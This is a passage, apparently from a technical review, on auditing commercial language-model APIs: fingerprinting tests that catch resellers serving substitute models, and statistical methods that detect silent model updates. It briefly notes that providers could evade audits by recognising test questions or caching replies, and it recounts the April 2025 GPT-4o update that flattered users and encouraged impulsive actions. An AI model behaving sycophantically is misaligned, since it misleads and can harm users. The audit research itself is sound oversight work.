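KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section, here with logarithms to base 2. Comparing P directly with Q gives an infinite divergence if P includes an answer that never appears in Q, which is very common in small samples. Comparing each distribution with their average M avoids this. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result, which always lies between 0 and 1.

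One of the two imaginary models from the first section always answers 42, and the other does so 30% of the time. Their average gives 42 a probability of 65%. KL(P‖M) is log₂(1/0.65), or 0.62, and KL(Q‖M) is 0.37, so the distance is 0.49. This is also the median distance on a single cell between two different models in Bruckner's census.

The auditor averages the distance over the k cells used:

s = (1/k) Σ JSD(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ)

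If s is at or below a threshold τ, the auditor accepts the claim. The threshold can't be zero, because 15 answers never reproduce a distribution exactly. When Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the two halves, the median distance over all cells was 0.140. The median distance between two different models was 0.463.

A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest endpoints but accepts more false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. Bruckner measured it with 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons of one model with another:

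| Question cells | Queries, at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Bruckner suggests 16 cells, or 240 queries, as a practical choice. An audit of that size costs a few cents at most, even for an expensive model. Using all 40 cells takes 360 more queries and lowers the error rate by only about two points.

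Some of the remaining errors may be correct matches. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's answers were only 0.141 away from those of the open-weight Qwen3-235B, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner's error rate treats the two as different models, so it includes cases where the test accepted one as the other, even if Palmyra X5 is really Qwen.

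### How far to trust a flag

An equal error rate of 7.3% doesn't mean that 92.7% of flags are right. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints and one in ten is false. On average the test flags 92.7 of the 100 false endpoints, but it also flags 65.7 of the 900 honest ones. Only about 59% of the flags are right. The same calculation with other shares of false endpoints gives very different results:

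| Share of endpoints that are false | Flags that are right | Accepted endpoints that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 35% | 87% | 4% |

The last row is close to the share of deviating endpoints that Gao and colleagues found. A flag is strong evidence in a market like that, but it is more likely to be a false alarm when the endpoint belongs to a large, reputable provider.

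An auditor who wants fewer false alarms can lower the threshold, but will then accept more false endpoints. Running the test again helps if the first result was due to chance, but some honest endpoints will fail every time. Bruckner's 7.3% comes from two halves of the same sample, collected over the same period and from the same mix of providers. A real audit compares two services, whose software can differ even when the model is the same.

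Bruckner could measure this difference because different providers sell many of the same models. Across 34 pairs of providers selling the same model, the median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for the split samples. The probability that a randomly chosen false claim produces a larger distance than a randomly chosen true one (the AUC) fell from 0.971 to 0.880, where 0.5 would be guessing. In ten of the 34 pairs, the two providers' answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Even for GPT-4, the distance between OpenAI's service and Microsoft's Azure was 0.392.

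A provider may have quantized the model, updated it or replaced it, and the auditor can't tell which from the distance alone. A flag is therefore reason to ask the provider for an explanation, or to test further, before accusing anyone of fraud.

### A test with a chosen false-positive rate

Bruckner's threshold comes from a large census of other models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a statistical test instead, which lets the auditor choose the false-positive rate. They send five questions with a fixed set of possible answers, 50 times each, and compare the answer counts with a stored reference sample of 1,000 answers per question. For each question, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. A formula then combines the five p-values into one,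 giving the smallest the most weight so that the test can still detect a difference that shows up in only one question.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with the false-positive rate set to 5%. For four of the models, they tested the claimed identity against the true model and 15 substitutes. With 250 requests, the average rate of correct decisions was above 99.5% for all four claimed models, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. With only 50 requests, the average rate was still about 98% for DeepSeek's model and 92% for GLM-5.3.

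These results are much better than Bruckner's, but the task was easier. There were 16 models instead of 165, the reference samples were far larger, and the honest endpoints ran with the same settings as the reference. When Miao and colleagues changed the settings, the test rejected some endpoints that still served the right model. The chosen rate of 5% accounts only for randomness in the answers, not for changes in settings.

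The base rate matters here too. If one endpoint in ten is false, only 69% of the test's flags would be correct at a 5% false-positive rate, even if it caught every false endpoint. At a 1% false-positive rate, 92% would be correct.

The auditor can also use the same counts to detect a reseller that sends only some requests to a substitute. If the claimed model's answers have distribution P₀, the substitute's have Pₛ, and a fraction π of requests go to the substitute, the answers the customer sees have distribution (1 − π)P₀ + πPₛ. With reference samples for several possible substitutes, the auditor can find the substitute and the value of π that make the observed answers most probable. In simulations, the estimate of π became more accurate with more requests.

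### Eight crafted questions

LLMmap needs far fewer queries because its questions get longer and more revealing replies. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising questions. Some asked about the model's maker or training, some were dangerous requests that most models refuse, and others were moral questions such as "Is racism wrong?" or sentences that mixed languages. A search procedure then picked eight that worked well together. A question that reveals little by itself can be useful if it distinguishes two models that the other questions do not.

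An embedding model converts the questions and replies into vectors, and a small neural network uses those vectors to identify which model replied. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on replies collected under 75 configurations per model, with varying system prompts and sampling settings, and tested it on configurations left out of training. The network identified the right model out of 42 in 95.3% of tests with eight questions and about 90% with three. When they added a model to the catalogue without retraining the network, accuracy for that model averaged 81%.

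In this test LLMmap worked well despite hidden system prompts, but a service built for one purpose may refuse its questions or answer them unusually. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore uses questions that suit the service, such as medical questions for a medical assistant. It sends the same questions to every candidate model, has the candidates continue the service's replies, and compares their answers to follow-up questions. With 27 candidates and 18 different system prompts, it identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than the baseline.

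### Comparing whole replies

Gao and colleagues' test doesn't need special questions or a catalogue. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, such as requests to continue a Wikipedia article, to both the suspect endpoint and a trusted copy of the model. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how different the two sets of replies are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

x and x′ are replies from one source, y and y′ are replies from the other, E is the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two texts are. A simple k counts the positions where two texts have the same character. If both sources run the same model, replies are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the value is close to zero. To judge whether the value is too large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets differ by at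 least as much.

Zhang and colleagues compared LLMmap with Gao and colleagues' MMD test on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutes. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. The comparison favours LLMmap because all three substitutes were in its catalogue. The MMD test can detect a substitute that nobody has catalogued, though it can't identify it.

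### The right model with the wrong settings

Identifying the model is not enough to know how the service behaves. LLMmap correctly identified the model behind all three shadow endpoints that sold Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the endpoints' accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

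LLMmap is designed to ignore a model's settings. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) tries to recognise the settings too, so that regulators can check whether a service still runs in the configuration they examined. It uses 25 open-weight models in 237 configurations, which differ in system prompt, temperature or quantization. In a few, the weights had also been edited to remove the model's refusals.

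The auditor asks the model for a long random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and treats it as a string of zeros and ones. A program computes 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and a classifier uses them to identify the configuration. This works because models are bad at producing random sequences. At more than about three quarters of steps, one word was more than twice as likely as the other, and this preference depends on the model's settings as well as its weights.

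With 32 sequences, FLIPS identified the right configuration 77% of the time, while a version of LLMmap retrained for the same task reached at most 33%. FLIPS almost never got the underlying model wrong, and most of its errors were about the system prompt or quantization. Models instructed to act as a conservative or a liberal were among the hardest to recognise, at 57% and 55%. Such instructions can greatly change a model's answers to political questions.

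Resellers can also choose settings that no auditor has catalogued. Richardeau and colleagues left out 10% of the configurations during training and tested whether FLIPS could identify them as new. It flagged 41% of the samples from new configurations, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Most of the new configurations differed from a known one in a single setting, which made them easy to mistake for it.

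### Whether one model derives from another

A model's owner may instead want to know whether somebody has trained the model further and released it under another name. One-word answers give some evidence of ancestry. In Bruckner's census, the model with the most similar answers belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing. But further training can hide the connection. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models derives from Llama 3.3, yet its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

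Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, compare how two models react to the same typing errors. They take four programming prompts and make four damaged versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers every prompt ten times, which makes 200 replies per model. An embedding model converts the replies to vectors, and the change from the original prompt to a damaged one gives a vector rᵢ, scaled to length 1. The score for a source model S and a suspected descendant T is

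τ = (1/K) Σ (rᵢˢ − r̄ˢ) · (rᵢᵀ − r̄ᵀ)

where K is the number of damaged prompts, here 16, and r̄ is the model's average change. Subtracting the average removes whatever a model does in response to every typing error, leaving its reaction to each particular one. The score is high if both models react to the same errors in the same way.

SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 in tests with 13 source models and 149 possible descendants. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 40% of the true descendants. On the same benchmark, LLMmap had an AUC of 0.632 and Gao and colleagues' test had 0.661. When Han and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that SetPrint compared reactions to different errors, it did no better than guessing. A model's ancestry is therefore much harder to establish from its outputs than its identity, even with 200 replies from each model.

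The methods differ mostly in how much the auditor has to prepare:

| Source | What the auditor sends | What the auditor needs first | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | 240 to 600 one-word questions | The claimed model's answers to the same questions | 7.3% to 9.5% equal error rate, 165 models |
| Miao and colleagues | Five questions, 50 times each | 5,000 answers from the claimed model | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four claimed models |
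| Pasquini and colleagues | Eight crafted questions | A classifier trained on the candidates | 95.3% right among 42 models |
| Gao and colleagues | Ordinary prompts | Full replies from a trusted copy | 4.7% false positives and 18.7% misses in a small trial |
| Richardeau and colleagues | 32 requests for a random sequence | About 300 sequences per known configuration | 77% right among 237 configurations |
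| Han and colleagues | 20 prompts, ten times each | The source model's replies to the same prompts | 40% of descendants found at 1% false positives |

A provider that recognises an audit's questions or imitates the claimed model's answers can weaken any of these tests.

### How a conversation changes the fingerprint

All these methods take their reference sample from new conversations. Tian shows that such a reference can fail once a conversation is under way. In the experiments, the claimed model answered the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation and a cheaper substitute answered the rest. A reseller has a reason to do this because the customer's program resends the whole conversation with every request, which makes the later turns the most expensive.

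Tian first tried text classifiers like those described in the previous section. They flagged a reply if it looked less like the claimed model's writing than about 95% of that model's own replies did. The table shows how often the best classifier flagged the substitute's first reply. The last column shows the rate after Tian retrained it on conversations in which one model took over from another.

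| Claimed model | Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% | 57% |

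A substitute model's replies take on the style of the earlier turns. Across ten pairs of models, having the substitute take over a conversation multiplied the classifier's odds in favour of the claimed model by more than 600 on average. To check that style was the cause, Tian had the earlier turns rewritten in the style of a third model, and the substitute's replies then became more like that model's. Retraining the classifier recovered part of the loss for most pairs, but none of it when MiniMax replaced Sonnet. MiniMax was not among the models the classifier had been trained to recognise, and an auditor rarely knows in advance which substitute a reseller will use.

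Questions about random numbers have the opposite problem. They still caught every substitute, but they also flagged genuine models. Tian set the threshold to flag about 5% of sessions in new conversations, then asked the same questions partway through long ones. There, the test flagged the real Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of sessions, MiniMax M3 in 53% and Google's Gemma 3 27B in all of them. Gemma's random digit was 3 in 94% of answers in new conversations and 7 in 77% of answers in long ones. When its reference came from new conversations, Gao and colleagues' test rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials.

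A model's favourite digit in a new conversation poorly predicts its favourite digit after four turns about something else, because the earlier turns affect its answer. Answers to questions about obscure facts are more stable. Tian tested a method based on such questions on two open-weight models, and it flagged 97% of substitutes and 3% of long sessions in which the claimed model was answering. The method first needs a set of facts on which the claimed model answers consistently, and for a third model Tian found only six.

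### The Lineup test

Tian's solution is to collect the reference sample from the same conversation. The test, called Lineup, ranks the reseller's reply among replies that the real model gives at the same point:

1. The auditor takes a conversation with the reseller and sends everything up to a certain turn to the developer's own service, m times. Tian used m = 4.
2. A program scores all five replies for how much they resemble the claimed model's writing. Tian mostly used a classifier's score.
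3. The auditor counts how many of the four reference replies score lower than the reseller's reply. If that number is b, then u = (b + V)/(m + 1), where V is a random number between 0 and 1. A small u means that the reply looks less like the claimed model than the model's own replies do. Random draws also settle ties.
4. The auditor repeats this for k turns and computes F = −2 Σ ln uₜ, which is large if the values of u tend to be small.
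5. The auditor rejects the reseller's claim if F exceeds the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For four turns, that is 15.5.

Suppose the four values of u are 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.08 (invented figures). Then F is 17.7 and the auditor rejects the claim. No single turn would have been convincing, since even the lowest value only just reaches the usual 5% level.

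The test is valid because, if the reseller is honest, all five replies are independent draws from the same model given the same conversation. The reseller's reply is then equally likely to have any of the five ranks, and adding V makes u uniform between 0 and 1. This is true whatever score the auditor uses, so a bad score doesn't increase the false-positive rate, though it makes the test miss more substitutes. Because the auditor collects new references at each turn, u is uniform whatever the earlier turns produced, so F follows the chi-squared distribution.

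The auditor also needs several turns. With four references, a reply that scores below all of them has a u between 0 and 0.2, so u falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. From one turn, the auditor can therefore catch at most 25% of substitutes at the 5% level, however good the score is.

Tian tested Lineup on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with 160 honest sessions and 240 sessions in which one of three substitutes took over. After four turns, Lineup flagged 5.6% of the honest sessions and 81% of the sessions with a substitute. The detection rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when Luna or DeepSeek did. The 16 reference replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet and 12 cents for Sol.

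A classifier with a fixed threshold did almost as well on the same sessions, catching 77%, but only after Tian calibrated it on honest sessions collected at the same time with the same settings. Auditors seldom have such sessions, and Lineup's main advantage is that it doesn't need them. Tian also tried an MMD test on the same replies, using an embedding model to measure similarity. It caught every substitute after four turns and flagged 5% of honest sessions, so the choice of reference seems to matter more than the choice of statistic.

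The argument for the test's validity depends on the auditor collecting the references with the same sampling settings and amount of reasoning as the reseller's replies, and at about the same time. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Tian blames the delay, although the amount of reasoning also differed between the two runs.

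If one reseller in ten is dishonest, a single Lineup flag is correct about 62% of the time, hardly better than a flag from Bruckner's test. But the auditor can run a second session with a new conversation and accuse only resellers that fail both. If dishonest resellers use the substitute in both sessions and the results are independent, this catches 66% of them, and 96% of the accusations are correct. The calculation doesn't hold for an honest reseller whose settings differ from the reference, because that difference may make the reseller fail both sessions.

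## Detecting that a model has changed

Tian's Lineup test compares a reseller's replies with fresh ones from the developer. An auditor who suspects that the developer has changed the model has no second source to compare against, so the reference sample has to be one collected earlier. The auditor then tests whether today's outputs under a given model name come from the same distribution as last month's.

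An unchanged name is weak evidence that a model hasn't changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what a provider can change while keeping the same name: the weights, the system prompt, the search component, the misuse filters, the sampling settings, the serving software and the hardware. They call a name stable over some period or group of users if every request from that period or group reaches the same configuration. If the name isn't stable, a safety finding may be correct about the tested configuration, but later users can't tell whether they are using it.

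OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to its replies, which is supposed to change when the configuration does. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to support a finding, including those with a date, which supposedly refer to a frozen version. The code doesn't show whether a change affected the model's behaviour, so the auditor has to look at the outputs.

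### The reference sample and the schedule

The null hypothesis is that the model gives every reply to every prompt the same probability as before. An auditor can check this on only a few prompts, so a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

The auditor has to collect the reference sample before there is reason to suspect a change, and should save the full replies along with the prompts, settings and dates, because it may be impossible to collect more later. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that by 17 August 2026, ten of the 15 models it names were no longer available, including four of the eight in its main results. It also helps to collect the sample over several days, to show how much an unchanged model varies from day to day.

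Frequent tests catch a change sooner but produce more false alarms. If the model never changes, a daily test with a false-positive rate of 5% gives about 18 false alarms a year, and an hourly test gives 438. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an auditor who tests daily for a year would report a change only when a p-value is below 0.00014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm that year below 5%, but it makes small changes harder to detect.

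Another solution is to require a second failure on fresh replies, as with Lineup. If the two results are independent, daily testing gives about one false alarm a year. A lasting change will usually show up in both tests, while a temporary fault often won't.

### One letter and one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect changes by sending a model the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. They ignore the token and use the log-probabilities that the service returns for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

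Reading the log-probabilities removes the randomness of the draw, but they still fluctuate between identical requests. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch slightly affects its arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different processors. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each log-probability as a random quantity and compare averages:

1. The auditor sends "x" ten times on each of the two dates. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor gives it the lowest log-probability in that list.
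2. For each of the m tokens seen, the auditor computes its average log-probability on the first date, aᵢ, and on the second, bᵢ.
3. The test statistic is the average absolute difference, S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
4. As in the MMD test, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two dates many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.10, −2.50 and −4.00 last month and have −0.13, −2.30 and −4.10 today. Then S is the average of the absolute differences, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.10, which is 0.11. If the model normally fluctuates by that much, many shuffles will also reach 0.11, and the auditor has no evidence of a change.

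Ten replies in each group are too few for hourly testing with a Bonferroni correction. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 replies into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups doesn't change S, so the exact p-value can't be lower than 1 in 92,378. A year of hourly tests would require a p-value below about 1 in 175,000. The test therefore couldn't detect even a complete replacement of the model, so an auditor who tests hourly needs larger samples or a different rule.

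The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned some versions for between one and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. These conversations were ordinary exchanges with GPT-4, which made the fine-tuning realistic and hard to detect. In other versions, they removed some of the weights or added random noise to them.

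The table compares log-probability tracking with two tests that use only the model's text output. AUC measures how well each method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | AUC on TinyChange | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
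| Gao and colleagues' MMD test on replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could reliably detect a single step of full fine-tuning, even though the prompt was just the letter "x", which was unrelated to the training conversation. This works because a training step usually changes all of a model's weights a little. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about 0.01. The method also detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions detected a change only after about one in 16 had been removed, and the MMD test only after about half had been.

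All three tests had trouble with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. After one training step, LoRA had changed one of the models about 1/3,000 as much as full fine-tuning had. The overall AUC of 0.915 is therefore an average over changes that the method almost always detects and others that it mostly misses.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. Their program compared the latest 24 replies from each endpoint with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule excludes many changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

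The program still reported 37 changes across 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The reported changes are probably real differences in the outputs, but their causes are unknown. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

The main limitation is access. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

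### Prompts with two tied answers

An auditor who sees only text can reach almost the same sensitivity by choosing prompts carefully. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called B3IT. They look for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

A model computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough.

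The general result is a signal-to-noise ratio for small changes:

SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀJᵀΣJh

T is the temperature, h is the direction in which the update moves the weights, J describes how the token scores respond to the weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the token draw. If one token scores clearly higher than the rest, the model almost always gives that token at a low temperature. As the temperature falls, Σ shrinks to zero faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. If two tokens are tied for the highest score, Σ doesn't shrink to zero, and the ratio grows without limit.

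Exact ties are common enough to use because computers round numbers. In a tie, small fluctuations in the log-probabilities determine which token the model outputs, so a border input can give different answers even at a temperature of 0.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending many very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. They then collect 50 replies to each of five border inputs as the reference sample. Each later test uses three replies per input, or 15 in all.

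In theory, the simplest test rejects the hypothesis that the model is unchanged if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. On a border input, where two tokens are equally likely, three replies from an unchanged model all agree a quarter of the time, so the test would have a false-positive rate of 25% with one such input. With five independent border inputs, an unchanged model gives three matching replies on all five only about once in a thousand tests. If an update has broken all five ties, all five produce matching replies every time.

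B3IT measures the difference between two samples by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share. It averages this distance over five inputs and compares the average with a threshold.

On TinyChange variants of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87. At the same cost, the best alternative that reads only text reached 0.61, and raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year. Log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year for one request an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. B3IT's $2.20 covers a full test of 15 requests every hour.

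The method does not work on every endpoint. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts tried. The auditor also has to search again for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer model. The other seven are unconfirmed, so the false-positive rate on commercial services is still unknown.

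### Finding out what changed

Both methods react to almost any change in the weights, but they don't show how the model's behaviour has changed. A single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation will rarely affect users, yet it can be flagged in the same way as a change that makes the model help with crimes. To learn what changed, the auditor has to measure particular behaviours before and after.

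For a behaviour whose rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent replies needed on each date is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means the auditor will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five.

| Rate before | Rate after | Replies needed on each date |
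|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

If a model starts giving dangerous advice in 2% of relevant conversations instead of 1%, the number of people affected doubles, but confirming the rise takes about 4,600 replies. If a very large reference sample has already established the old rate as 1%, about 980 new replies are enough. By contrast, a harmless update may be detectable from ten one-token replies.

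A cheap detector can still save money, because the auditor can run it every hour and pay for the larger measurement only after an alarm. But the auditor must already have the first 2,300 replies, and so must choose in advance which behaviours to track. The developer's description of an update is not always a reliable guide for choosing them, because training on a narrow subject can change behaviour on other subjects.

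Choosing questions carefully somewhat reduces the number needed. The blogger NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, tested the common complaint that companies quietly make their models worse after launch. Claude Opus 5.5 was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of 2,336 candidate questions, so those questions would rarely reveal a small change. NinjaHawk kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and asked them every day. This is similar to using border inputs, except that the score measures something users care about.

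Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. These differences are within the noise, but the test could only detect changes of at least about 6.6 percentage points between two ten-day periods. When NinjaHawk set the model to its lowest reasoning effort, accuracy fell by 8.3 points (standard error 4.5) and the number of output tokens fell by 62%. Tracking output tokens would therefore detect a cut in reasoning much sooner than tracking accuracy.

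A measured change in behaviour can also be mistaken for a loss of capability. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4, and many people concluded that the model had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that its behaviour had changed on certain prompts, but there was no evidence of lost capability. Users needed slightly different prompts to get the same quality of work. To tell a change in behaviour from a loss of capability, an auditor has to test the same ability with several wordings.

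### A fairness audit one year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a fairness audit over 13 months. The models played a venture investor deciding whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name, gender, origin and university varied across 216 profiles. Each model saw every profile 25 times, giving 5,400 replies per run.

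Four models took part in September 2025, and only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini requested the same dated version with identical prompts on 14 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, and again five weeks later. The table shows some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations:

| Founder's characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
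|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Woman | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French name (compared with white American) | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university (compared with US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects in the audit gave a p-value of 0.005 for the change between the two Septembers. The bias pattern therefore seems to have changed, but we can't tell from the audit which of the nine effects did. Each run has 5,400 replies but only 36 founder names, and replies about the same name are not independent, so Facchini treated the name as the unit of analysis. The Holm correction multiplied the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The smallest, 0.015 for the fall in the French premium, became 0.131.

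The October run is a useful check on ordinary variation. The elite premium changed about ten times as much over the year as over the next five weeks, and the French premium about four times as much. The effect of being a woman changed by the same amount in both periods, so that change may well be noise.

The 2025 records don't include the model name that the service returned with each reply, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 wrote the replies is the program that sent the requests. There was also only one run on each date, which gives little indication of how much separate runs normally differ. The result is good evidence that a year-old audit may no longer describe a model, but weaker evidence that OpenAI changed this one.

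### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also by OpenAI, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time as 500 million. The company changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

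OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

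The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied on signs of what users liked. OpenAI suspects that the flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Flattery could therefore improve the results of both the training and the trial.

A small test could have detected the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's account gives no rates, but if the share of sycophantic replies had doubled from 10% to 20%, about 200 replies from each version would probably have revealed it. Log-probability tracking or B3IT, if applied to an API that served the new version, would very likely have detected that the model had changed, because the update involved far more than one step of training. But OpenAI already knew it had changed the model. It needed to know whether the model had become more sycophantic,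 which neither method can show.

### Causes of false alarms

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the auditor wants to know. Chauvin and colleagues count any lasting difference in the outputs as a change, whatever its cause. An auditor who only wants to know whether the developer has retrained the model would regard a new system prompt as a false alarm, while one who cares about behaviour would not. Several causes produce alarms without any change in the weights, and each tends to show in a different way:

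| Cause | How it tends to show |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Log-probabilities vary between requests that reach different processors, and the text changes mostly where two tokens are nearly tied |
| Serving software | Many log-probabilities shift slightly at the same moment and stay there, or the format of the tokens changes |
| System prompt | Tone, refusals or opinions change suddenly, and the number of input tokens for a fixed prompt may rise |
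| Caching (reusing stored replies) | Repeated requests return identical replies, and the log-probabilities stop fluctuating |

Chauvin and colleagues saw one provider's tokens suddenly look different while their probabilities stayed the same, and they suspect a superficial change in how the provider's software converts tokens to text. Caching could mislead B3IT in particular, because a border input that always returns the same stored answer looks like one whose tie has been broken. A provider could also use caching to hide a real change. Slightly varying the prompt helps in both cases.

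Some of these causes matter a great deal to users. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's serving systems in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. They also cite three incidents that year when Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. An auditor who dismissed every alarm not caused by a change in weights would have missed all of these.

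Some models also vary a lot without any identifiable cause. In Facchini's audit, the elite premium of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. An auditor should therefore check the reference sample for swings of similar size before reporting a change.

### How long a profile stays valid

A behavioural profile can go out of date when the developer changes the model or withdraws it and moves users to a successor. Auditors don't control when either happens. Facchini reviewed documents from six firms and found notice periods of zero to six months for changes and withdrawals. New York City, by contrast, treats a bias audit of hiring software as valid for up to a year.

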